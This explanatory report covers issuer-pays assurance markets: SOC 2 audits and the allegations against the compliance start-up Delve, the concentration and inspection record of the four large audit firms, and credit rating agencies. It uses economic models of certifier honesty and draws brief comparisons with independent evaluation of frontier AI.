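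SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and it can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only a licensed accounting firm can sign the report. The supplier chooses and pays that firm, so SOC 2 is an issuer-pays arrangement. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and software, calls regimes like SOC 2 "intentionally viral" in *Delve into compliance theatre*. A company with a report has to vet its own suppliers, and the easiest way is to ask them for one too.

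### Type I and Type II

Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the design of the company's procedure on a given date could achieve this. For a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether the company kept its promise over a period, often three to twelve months. The auditor usually picks a sample of people who left and looks up when their accounts were closed.

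A Type I report is a point-in-time assessment. A Type II report is stronger evidence, but a buyer who reads it in December may be relying on tests of what happened in spring.

The strength of a Type II report also depends on how many cases the auditor checks, which few readers notice. If a company was late in revoking access for one in ten departing employees, an auditor who checks 25 departures has a 93% chance of finding at least one failure, while an auditor who checks five has a 41% chance. If neither finds a failure, both will write that they noted no exceptions.

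### What the software automates

Companies used to send their auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance-automation platforms such as Vanta and Drata now connect to the client's systems and collect the evidence in a dashboard. The software can check whether every departing employee's account was closed, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on a sample. Even accountants who dislike the platforms' marketing accept that the tools make the work faster, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy.

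Most platforms are not accounting firms, so they can't sign the reports. They refer clients to firms that can, and some have built networks of small firms, a few of which have operations overseas. There are now dozens of platforms, and they dominate online search results for SOC 2, so a start-up that needs its first report will probably find a platform before it finds an auditor. Thoropass combined an accounting firm with its software business, according to YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile.

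Vendors advertise continuous monitoring, but only some of the work is continuous:

| Task | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence, such as which laptops are encrypted | The platform | Constantly, where it connects to the client's systems |
| Fix the problems it finds | The client | When the client gets round to it |
| Decide what to test and how | The auditor | Once per examination |
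| Judge whether the evidence supports the client's claims | The auditor | Once per examination, usually once a year |

A compliance dashboard can show every hour that all the listed laptops are encrypted, even if nobody has added the contractors' laptops to the list. An independent reviewer has to notice the gap, and may look only once a year. Continuous testing of AI has the same limit. A service could attack an AI agent every night and record the results, but someone independent still has to check whether those attacks suit what the agent now does. Otherwise, the customer gets recent test results but relies on an outdated judgment of whether the tests are suitable.

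### Price, speed and referrals

Reliable price figures are scarce. ComplianceHub, a website whose figures are hard to check, puts Vanta's SOC 2 Express packages at around $5,000. The most detailed account of a sale is *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), by an anonymous former client of Delve, a start-up that promised compliance in days. According to the client, Delve offered a price of $15,000 and lowered it to $6,000 when the client threatened to choose a competitor.

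The lower price of $6,000 also included certification to ISO 27001, an international information security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. Even if the whole price had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver writes that the client got an automated scan instead.

DeepDelver's company spent about four hours on the work, plus two hours per employee, which would come to 44 hours for a company of 20. Doing the job properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

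A low price doesn't prove that the work is bad. Suppose that an examination costs $20,000, of which $12,000 pays for gathering evidence and $8,000 for the auditor's judgement. If software cuts the cost of gathering evidence to $2,000, the price can fall to $10,000 without any loss of quality. A firm that charges $5,000 must also have spent less on judgement. Its report will look much the same, so a client that only wants something to show customers will pick the cheaper firm.

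Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the magazine that mid-sized firms face intense pressure on fees. For auditors who depend on referrals, losing the source of those referrals is a bigger worry. A hypothetical small firm has 200 clients that each pay $2,000 a year, 180 of them referred by one platform. The firm could lose $360,000 a year if it upsets the platform, compared with $2,000 if it upsets a client it found itself.

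DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients used one of two audit firms over six months, and recalls Delve saying that it had never failed an audit. A platform that sells itself on such a record has a reason to drop strict auditors, and it can shop for lenient ones on behalf of all its clients at once.

There appear to be no public figures on how many small firms rely on platforms in this way, or on how often their reports miss problems. Most of the named critics work for established audit firms, which would benefit if clients paid more. The vendors argue that they have made SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The critics and the vendors can both be right, because tools that help careful auditors also make it easier for careless ones to sign more reports.

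### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and investors later valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that anyone could open a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports. In March 2026, DeepDelver published an analysis of those drafts and accused Delve of fraud.

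Delve has denied the accusation, first in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* and then in a longer statement by its chief executive, Karun Kaushik. The two sides agree on more of the facts than the word "fraud" suggests:

| Subject | What Delve accepts | What DeepDelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reports | It gave clients drafts based on auditors' templates | The drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions |
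| Evidence | It supplied template board minutes, policies and risk assessments as starting points | Clients could submit these unchanged, as proof of meetings and checks that never happened |
| Auditors | It later removed firms that fell below its standards | The auditors signed whatever Delve gave them |
| Integrations | Some need manual work, but more than 120 are automated | Most are forms for uploading screenshots |

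The leaked drafts are the best evidence because other people can examine them. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts. This shows that Delve used a template, not that the reports were identical. Delve replied that standard wording is normal, which is reasonable for descriptions of common controls.

This answer is much weaker for the test results. All 259 Type II drafts contained the conclusion that the auditor could not test how the company deleted former customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had only a 2% chance of losing a customer in three months, the chance that none of the 259 would lose one is about 0.5%. All 259 drafts also recorded no significant changes in staff roles.

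Delve says that licensed auditors tested the controls themselves before issuing final reports. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for one company, Ziina, and found that only the digital signature had changed. It reports the same for other companies. This makes it hard to believe that anyone tested these particular controls separately for each client. The drafts don't show whether the auditors looked at other evidence, or what Delve's managers intended.

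According to a timeline reposted by Infinity Compliance, Delve also compared itself to tax preparation software and pointed out that it had never signed an audit report. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a tax authority doesn't rely on the software company for income, whereas an auditor in Delve's network may rely on Delve.

In April, Kaushik conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve offered all active customers free re-audits and penetration tests, and stopped any automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen the data and used it in a smear campaign, which may be true but doesn't change what was in the drafts.

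By then Delve had lost the backing of Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had helped launch it. Selin Kocalar, Delve's other founder, described this as parting ways. Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, said the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, as Hills reported for the news site Villpress.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed report, including Delve's clients, may be liable for it. Some of those clients knew more than they admitted. DeepDelver's company had no time to rewrite policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway, and it said nothing when Delve's software repeated the false claims to a customer.

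### How the AICPA responded

The AICPA was worried about platforms before the Delve case. Sensiba's *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry* reports that the AICPA's SOC 2 guide heavily emphasized auditors' independence in late 2022. In February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's post, the AICPA's magazine warned about rushed reports that differed only in the client's logo.

Ethics guidance followed in April. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can compromise an auditor:

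- relying on one platform for a large share of referrals
- letting the platform set the audit fee or the deadline
- giving the platform a right to sit in on talks with the client
- paying the platform for access to evidence
- promising not to disparage the platform.

An auditor who can't reduce such a threat to an acceptable level should turn down the work. If the platform belongs to the auditor's own network of firms, the auditor must also consider the platform's interests when judging independence. The guidance covers the right problems, but it binds accountants, and the AICPA has no similar authority over software companies, so a platform can look for another auditor if its current one resigns over such a threat.

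The AICPA's peer reviews could do more. In a peer review, accountants from outside the firm inspect a sample of its work, normally every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert warning reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, they should compare several, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the firm did not tailor its work to each client, reviewers can fail those engagements and require corrective action.

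Copying is much easier to find when a reviewer compares several reports instead of reading only one. If a firm copies half of its reports from a template, a reviewer who picks five at random has an 81% chance of getting at least two copies. But a firm that signs thousands of reports a year could still issue many bad ones between reviews.

In June, the AICPA began contacting review teams early to help them choose which files to inspect. It has also considered a quality badge for audit firms. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January, but better criteria won't help much if auditors don't test against them.

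### Whether buyers could tell good reports from bad

Some buyers looked beyond the report. DeepDelver recalls that quite a few large customers never opened it, but others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it couldn't answer them honestly. According to Clarence Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, the more common attitude is relief that the supplier has handed over a report, after which everyone moves on.

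Suppliers share SOC 2 reports only with selected readers, so a buyer with one report can't easily discover that hundreds of others contain the same sentences. But a close reader could have caught some faults from a single copy. In the Delve drafts, the result for a control on cyber insurance discussed security incidents and did not mention insurance. DeepDelver also found that Type II reports from Delve's usual auditor claimed to cover all five categories but listed tests only for security.

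The SOC 2 Quality Guild has published a checklist that buyers can use to check whether a report meets professional standards, whether the work supports the conclusions, and whether anything about the auditor undermines its independence. KPMG, which sells these audits, also advises companies to check an auditor's ties to its platform. The advice is sensible, but following it takes time, and the employee who approves a supplier often needs only to have a report on file.

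### Who gained most

Comparable figures for platforms, auditors and the AICPA do not appear to be public, so it is unclear which earned the most money. The platforms probably had the most bargaining power, because they reach the client first, can sell the audit as part of a package and can replace one auditor with another. The director of one audit firm offered DeepDelver a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for less than $2,000 in total, under a third of the price of Delve's package.

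Investors expected the platforms to grow. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers in spring 2026. If each paid $6,000 a year, its revenue would have been about $10 million, and its $300 million valuation would have been roughly 30 times revenue. Many customers may have paid more, so the multiple could be lower.

Only accountants can sign SOC 2 reports, but nothing limits how many of them compete for the same referrals, so the price of a signature fell. The AICPA owns the criteria and sells courses on them. It is working with AIUC to extend SOC 2 to AI agents, in a pilot due to launch fully in early 2027. The AICPA doesn't issue the reports, so it has less to lose than AIUC when an assessor refuses to pass a client, although its members still lose the fee.

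The Delve case doesn't seem to have weakened the platforms as a group. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve clients Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms.

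## Company accounts and the four large audit firms

The accountants who sign SOC 2 reports belong to a profession that developed around auditing company accounts. A company's directors prepare the accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The company pays the auditor, but investors and lenders rely on the opinion, so this too is an issuer-pays arrangement. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit nearly all of the largest British and American companies. Regulators re-examine a sample of the audits each year and publish the results, which nobody yet does for AI evaluators.

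### How eight firms became four

The law guarantees demand for audits because a company can change its auditor but can't go without one. Britain made annual audits compulsory for registered companies in 1900, and the United States required them for listed companies after the 1929 crash.

As companies expanded abroad, they wanted an auditor with staff in every country where they did business, and the audit firms merged to provide this. Eight firms served most large companies in the 1980s. Two mergers in 1989 created Ernst & Young (now EY) and Deloitte & Touche, and in 1998 Price Waterhouse joined Coopers & Lybrand to form PwC.

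That left five firms, until Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Andersen had approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients had already begun to leave, and most went to the four remaining firms. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

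The way companies choose auditors helps the four largest firms keep their position. The UK's Competition Commission found that finance directors and the heads of audit committees (the board members who oversee the audit) most often chose one of the four for its size and international coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Big Four influence could restrict competition in the audit market*. The Commission also worried that the professional backgrounds of those who choose auditors could restrict competition.

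A new firm would have to be very large to rival the four. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, calculated in its *Audit market and competition developments 2024 Update* (2024) that it would take the next eight firms combined to match even EY, the smallest of the four by fees from major UK audits.

### Market shares by clients and by fees

The four firms' share depends heavily on which companies are counted and whether it is measured by clients or money. The FTSE 100 figures below come from Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026), and the other UK figures come from the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025). The US figures come from Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* and *Audit fee trends 2026* (both 2026).

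| Companies | Date | Four firms' share of clients | Four firms' share of audit fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100, the largest UK-listed companies | May 2026 | 97% | – |
| FTSE 350 | 2024 | 87% | 98% |
| All UK public interest entities (listed companies, banks and some insurers) | 2024 | 60% | 91% |
| Large accelerated filers, the top US size category | March 2026 | about 90% | – |
| All companies reporting audit fees to the US securities regulator | Fiscal 2025 | – | 69% |

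Smaller firms' share of audits of UK public interest entities rose from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, but they earned only 9% of the fees. The pattern is similar in American initial public offerings. In the second quarter of 2026, the four large firms audited 71% of the companies going public, and those clients raised 98% of the money, according to Renaissance Capital's *How the Big Four Accounting Firms Ranked in the 2Q26 IPO Market* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion of the $104.8 billion total, but without it the four firms' share would still have been about 93%.

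In the FTSE 100, Deloitte, KPMG and PwC had 25 clients each, EY had 22 and mid-sized firms had three. These counts give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,360, close to the 2,500 that four equal firms would give. Calculated from fees, the index for the FTSE 350 was at least about 2,400 in 2024.

### Why a larger auditor might be more honest

Concentration does not clearly make auditors less honest. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a fault in a client's accounts and report it. She argued that a large auditor has more reason to report the faults it finds, because one dishonest opinion puts its income from all its other clients at risk.

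The argument starts from the cost of getting to know a client. An auditor that has done the work before can repeat it more cheaply than a newcomer, so each existing client is worth some extra profit, q. An auditor that refuses to approve misleading accounts may lose that client. If it approves them, there is a probability p that the public finds out, and it then loses a fraction f of the profit from its other n − 1 clients. In this simplified version, dishonesty pays only if:

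q > p × f × (n − 1) × q

If p is 10%, f is 20% and all clients are worth the same, an auditor with 50 clients or fewer gains more from dishonesty than it can expect to lose. For an auditor with 500 clients, the expected loss is about ten times the gain.

DeAngelo's argument that size protects audit quality depends on clients being able to leave. In a market of four firms, a company that loses faith in its auditor has only three obvious replacements, and some may have conflicts of interest. If this lowers f to 2%, an auditor needs more than 500 clients before honesty is more profitable than dishonesty.

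Researchers have also had trouble separating the effect of an auditor's size from the effect of the kind of client it attracts. *Can Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Differences in Audit-Quality Proxies Be Attributed to Client Characteristics?* (Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang, 2011) compared similar companies audited by large and smaller firms, and found that most of the large firms' apparent advantage in audit quality disappeared.

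### When one client matters too much

Andersen does not fit DeAngelo's argument well. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to reject bad accounts. But Enron was a huge client for the Houston office and for the partner in charge. When one of Andersen's technical experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

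This follows from the same formula. A partner whose pay depends on four clients has only three others to lose, so with the original values of p and f, the expected loss is 6% of the gain. A large firm benefits from its size only if it stops partners from acting like small firms, for example by having people with no stake in the client review their decisions.

Regulators may also hesitate to punish one of only four firms severely. In 2005, KPMG admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters in the United States. Prosecutors settled for $456 million and agreed to drop the criminal charge if KPMG kept to the terms. Many observers thought fear of another Andersen had influenced the prosecutors. In Britain, the FRC has since worked with the Bank of England, the financial regulator and the business department to simulate the failure of a large audit firm.

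Penalties can weaken competition even when they don't destroy a firm. Grant Thornton, one of the larger firms outside the four, retreated from large UK audits after being fined and is now trying to return, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026).

### What the inspectors find

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August 2026:

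| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Four firms combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Small differences between firms are weak evidence that one audits better than another. KPMG had about eight deficient audits and EY about three, but two equally good firms would differ by that much roughly one time in five. The fall in deficient audits across the four firms together is too large to be chance. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

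George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, suspects that the regulator became more lenient. He argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) that the earlier trend pointed to a 2025 rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms see a draft of their report and can ask the board to remove findings. The board approved the four reports over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all carried the same date, and Kramer thinks this may be because firms successfully challenged findings. The board's chair and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, and Kramer would like confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

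Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. A little outside evidence supports him. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators around the world found at least one fault in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 26% in 2022. Those inspections cover firms in the six largest international networks, so the American improvement is not part of a worldwide one. But regulators choose audits and define faults differently, and the American firms may simply have improved more. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would settle much of this, and the firms are free to show them to their clients' audit committees.

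British results are steadier. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspected audits, of which 79% were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. The share was at least 89% at each of the four large firms, 50% at BDO and 46% at firms outside the largest six, though the last figure represents only six of 13 audits. The FRC's pass rate isn't comparable with the PCAOB's deficiency rate, because an audit that needs limited improvements still passes under the FRC's system.

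In both countries, then, the four do better than their nearest challengers. This fits DeAngelo's argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the four have more money and experience. The usual remedy for concentration, moving clients to smaller firms, might therefore mean worse audits for some years.

### What a deficiency does and does not show

A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence when it signed, not that the accounts were wrong. If an auditor never checks whether a warehouse holds the stock that the company lists, the audit is deficient even if all the stock is there. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts.

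The profession has an interest in that comparison, which is less reassuring than it looks. Inspectors check the auditor's work but do not redo the company's accounts, so they could also miss an error that the auditor missed. They look at only selected parts of each audit, so a clean inspection does not rule out problems in the rest.

The rates also do not describe a firm's audits as a whole, because regulators mostly pick the riskier ones to inspect. The FRC tested how much this matters by adding a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms, and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. However, with 103 inspections across six firms, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

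### Consulting limits and rotation

Selling consulting to an audit client gives the auditor more to lose by upsetting that client. More than half of what Enron paid Andersen in 2000 was for services other than the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the PCAOB, banned auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems.

Research from that time conflicts. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson's *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam's *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002) found that auditors who sold more consulting to a client were no less willing to warn that it might fail. Both results could be true, because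 a public warning of failure is a much bigger decision than letting a client slightly overstate its profits. The case for the ban rests more on the incentive, and on Enron, than on measured harm.

Rotation rules require a company to change its auditor after a set time, so that the two don't grow too close and a new auditor checks the previous one's work. Large British companies must invite bids for their audit at least every 10 years and change firms after 20. American law lets a company keep the same firm, but the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must change every five years.

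A new auditor also knows less about the company. Italy has required rotation since the 1970s, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that audit quality there was lower in the first three years after a forced change than in later years.

Rotation has not opened the top of the British market to smaller firms either. FRC data show that 29 FTSE 350 companies changed auditor in 2024, all from one of the four to another. The rule can even reduce choice when combined with limits on consulting by auditors. Suppose a bank must replace Deloitte, buys a financial system from EY and doesn't want PwC because PwC audits its main rival. Only KPMG is left, and it knows this when it sets its price. The FRC therefore advises companies to plan ahead and avoid buying consulting from firms they may later need as auditors.

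### Joint audits and the 2019 study

After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the British government ordered several reviews of auditing. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its own review, *Statutory audit services market study*, in April 2019. The business department (BEIS) summarised its central proposals as closer regulation of audit committees, compulsory joint audits for FTSE 350 companies, an operational split between the four firms' audit and consulting businesses, and a review after five years.

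In a joint audit, two firms do the work and both sign the opinion. The CMA wanted to use joint audits to give smaller firms experience of large clients. Its chair argued in *Letter from Andrew Tyrie to Greg Clark* (Tyrie, 2019) that this would increase their capacity, widen choice and so raise quality. France has long required joint audits for companies with group accounts, which probably helped the French firm Mazars to grow. The disadvantages are the cost of a second firm and the risk that each firm relies on the other to find problems.

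Britain never adopted the proposal. The government came to prefer a milder version, managed shared audit, in which a smaller firm does part of the work alongside a larger one. Board Agenda noted that the bill that could have introduced it was missing from the King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned laws. A later bill would have replaced the FRC with a stronger regulator and created a new system for overseeing the audit market. According to AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform*, even this bill contained only a fraction of the original proposals. ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) reported that the government dropped the bill in January 2026 as too costly for large companies.

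Five years after the study, the FRC saw "no significant changes" in the supply of audits. Smaller firms increased their share of FTSE 350 audits from 4% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, but that share then stopped rising, and they still earn only 2% of the fees. The FRC does not aim to create a fifth large firm, because it thinks that would be very difficult.

### Operational separation

Only one of the structural proposals was adopted, without legislation. In 2020 the four firms agreed with the FRC to run their UK audit practices separately from their other businesses, so that auditors would not have to serve the consultants' commercial interests. Each audit practice still shares a name and owners with the rest of its firm. The FRC judged all four firms materially compliant for 2025 and says the change has improved audits.

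The timing makes it doubtful that separation deserves the credit. The FRC itself says audit quality had been improving since 2018, two years before separation began. Forvis Mazars, which was not part of the agreement, also improved over the past five years, though BDO, also outside it, remained poor. Separation may have helped, but fines, inspections and spending on staff changed during the same period.

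A full break-up would go further by ending the shared ownership. Jha (2026) reported in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'* that Australia was considering one in July 2026. A break-up would remove the conflict with consulting but leave the same number of audit firms.

### How far frontier AI resembles company auditing

Evaluators of frontier AI depend on large clients even more than the four audit firms do. The ten biggest audit fees in the FTSE 350 make up 31% of the total, but each of the four firms also has many smaller clients. In the example above, 51 clients made honesty profitable, but an evaluator of frontier models can't reach that number because there are not 51 frontier developers. Its reputation has to be valuable to others, such as donors, governments or insurers. Accenture has a large business to protect, but in Anthropic's case part of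 that business is selling Claude. KPMG's various roles in AIUC-1 create a similar mix of interests.

Reputation matters in both markets because readers can't judge the work directly. But company auditors work to settled standards, so an inspector can open the file years later and decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Evaluators have no agreed threshold for a dangerous capability, and two competent inspectors might disagree about whether a test for such a capability was good enough.

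Courts have also spent about a century deciding what auditors owe to people who rely on their work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender that had no contract with an auditor could sue it for fraud but not for ordinary negligence. Later courts and legislatures adjusted that rule. AI evaluators and their insurers have no comparable body of rulings to use in estimating what an evaluator might have to pay if it wrongly calls a model safe.

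The number of clients also affects regulation. According to Ideagen, 230 firms audited the 6,286 companies registered with the SEC in March 2026, so inspectors have plenty of audits to compare. If the PCAOB's 256 inspections of the four firms were a random sample, the firms' true deficiency rate would probably lie between 5% and 12%. An inspector who reviewed five reports by an AI evaluator and found one deficient could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 1% and 72%. A regulator of AI evaluators would therefore learn more from reading the evidence in each report closely than from publishing a score for each firm.

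## Credit ratings and the three large agencies

Credit rating agencies judge whether a company or government will repay what it borrows, whereas auditors examine a company's accounts. S&P, Moody's and Fitch have dominated the business for decades. S&P's ratings run from AAA, the safest, to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Investors call ratings of BBB− or better investment grade, and lower ones junk. The borrower, called the issuer when it sells bonds, usually chooses and pays the agency.

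A bond can last 30 years, so the agency keeps monitoring the issuer after the sale and can raise, lower or withdraw the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) explains that the issuer pays a fee when it sells the bond and then an annual fee for as long as the bond is outstanding. Rating agencies were therefore selling continuous assurance long before anyone tested an AI model. S&P Global alone had more than a million ratings outstanding at the end of 2024.

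### How official recognition protected the largest agencies

Investors originally paid for ratings by buying printed manuals. From 1936, American regulators restricted banks' purchases of junk bonds, so a bank had to consider a bond's rating even if it disagreed with the rating. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to copy each other's manuals instead of buying their own.

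In 1975 the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that SEC staff gave this status to S&P, Moody's and Fitch, added only four more agencies by 2000, and never defined it, an approach it describes as "we know it when we see it". Mergers brought the number back down to three, and the SEC admitted no other newcomer until 2003. An agency without the status struggled to attract issuers, which made it hard to become nationally recognised.

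A 2006 law replaced this with a formal application process, and ten agencies held the status at the end of 2024. Registration is much weaker than accreditation, because the law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC's staff say registration is not a "seal of approval".

In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules, but many investors still rely on ratings. An Open Banker opinion piece that favours smaller agencies points to CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, which accepts ratings from only the three large agencies in several of its investment programmes.

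### Who rates what

The three large agencies accounted for 94.15% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007, according to an SEC staff report (2025). The table shows their shares by type of debt, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated from the shares of all ten agencies.

| Type of debt | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Largest other agency | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
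| Government | 55% | 34% | 10% | KBRA, 0.6% | about 4,270 |
| Companies | 44% | 26% | 17% | Egan-Jones, 7% | about 2,910 |
| Financial institutions | 39% | 25% | 24% | DBRS, 6% | about 2,810 |
| Insurers | 32% | 12% | 15% | A.M. Best, 33% | about 2,500 |
| Asset-backed securities | 20% | 27% | 20% | DBRS, 23% | about 2,170 |
| All ratings | 50% | 32% | 12% | DBRS, 3% | about 3,670 |

The overall figure overstates concentration in most of the market because government debt makes up 77% of all ratings. It is also a poor measure of who is winning business now, because old ratings remain in the count for years.

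The large agencies earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue in 2023 and employed 81% of its analysts. Medium-sized agencies earned 6.7% with about 16% of the analysts, so the large ones earned nearly three times as much per analyst. This may be because they rate bigger bonds, or because issuers pay extra for a familiar name.

Smaller agencies have done best in asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans. In 2023 KBRA rated 63% of new American securities backed by commercial mortgages without a government guarantee, measured by value, which was a larger share than Moody's or S&P rated. The agencies' shares add up to far more than 100% because a deal usually carries several ratings.

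An agency can also lose this business quickly. In 2022 DBRS rated nine of the 25 deals that pooled mortgages from many borrowers. In 2023 it rated none of the 26. The figures show how easily issuers can leave an agency out, but not whether they left DBRS out because it was too strict, because it was too expensive or for another reason.

### What a monopoly certifier chooses to reveal

Economists have modeled whether competition makes certifiers more informative or more honest. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) presents one of the best-known models, in which a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality passes a minimum standard.

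For example, suppose that products are worth anything from £0 to £100, with every value equally likely, and that only the seller knows a product's worth. A monopoly certifier announces that it will certify anything worth at least £0. Buyers offer nothing for an uncertified product, because they assume its seller has something to hide. They offer £50, the average value, for a certified one, so every seller will pay up to £50 for a certificate. By charging £50, the certifier collects the whole value of the market while telling buyers nothing they didn't already know.

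If it published each product's exact worth instead, sellers of poor products would stay away. Its most profitable fee would then be £25, which only sellers of the better half of products would pay. Its average income per seller would fall from £50 to £12.50.

Competition can break this arrangement. A rival could offer an exact report to sellers whose products are worth much more than £50, and they would gain by switching. The average worth of the remaining products would then fall, giving the next-best sellers a reason to switch too. Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full disclosure.

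The result depends on the certifier always doing what it announced. The certifier may reveal very little, but it never lies or accepts a bribe. Lizzeri's model is therefore most useful for questions about how much detail certifiers disclose, such as why a certificate often states only that the holder passed.

### Why honesty may need high prices

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that can take a bribe. Quality runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and an honest certificate costs p. A seller of quality q receives q − p with a certificate, while sellers without one receive the average value of uncertified products. These payoffs are equal at q = 2p, so only sellers above that point buy certificates, and demand is 1 − 2p.

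Sellers below that point receive p without a certificate. A false top grade would bring them 1, so they will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the bribe:

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

Here c is the cost of an inspection and λ is the share of the bribe's value that reaches the certifier. The discount factor δ is how much the certifier values a pound next period compared with a pound now.

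Products in this example are again worth up to £100, inspections cost nothing, the certifier receives the whole bribe and δ is 0.9. At the monopoly price of £25, the certifier earns an average of £12.50 a period, and its future profits are worth £112.50 today. That is more than the largest bribe, £75, so it stays honest. If two certifiers shared the work equally, each would have only £56.25 to lose and would take the bribe. No other price would keep both honest. This is why Strausz calls honest certification a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve better than several.

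Price competition makes things worse. If rivals push the price p down to the inspection cost c, the certifier makes no profit and so loses nothing by being caught. The cheapest SOC 2 audits may have this problem.

Strausz also found that honesty can require a higher price than a monopolist would choose, because a higher price leaves a dishonest seller with less to gain from a false certificate. In the example, the safest price is about £29, but charging £29 instead of £25 makes a difference only if δ lies between about 0.854 and 0.857, so the need for a healthy profit margin is the more practical lesson.

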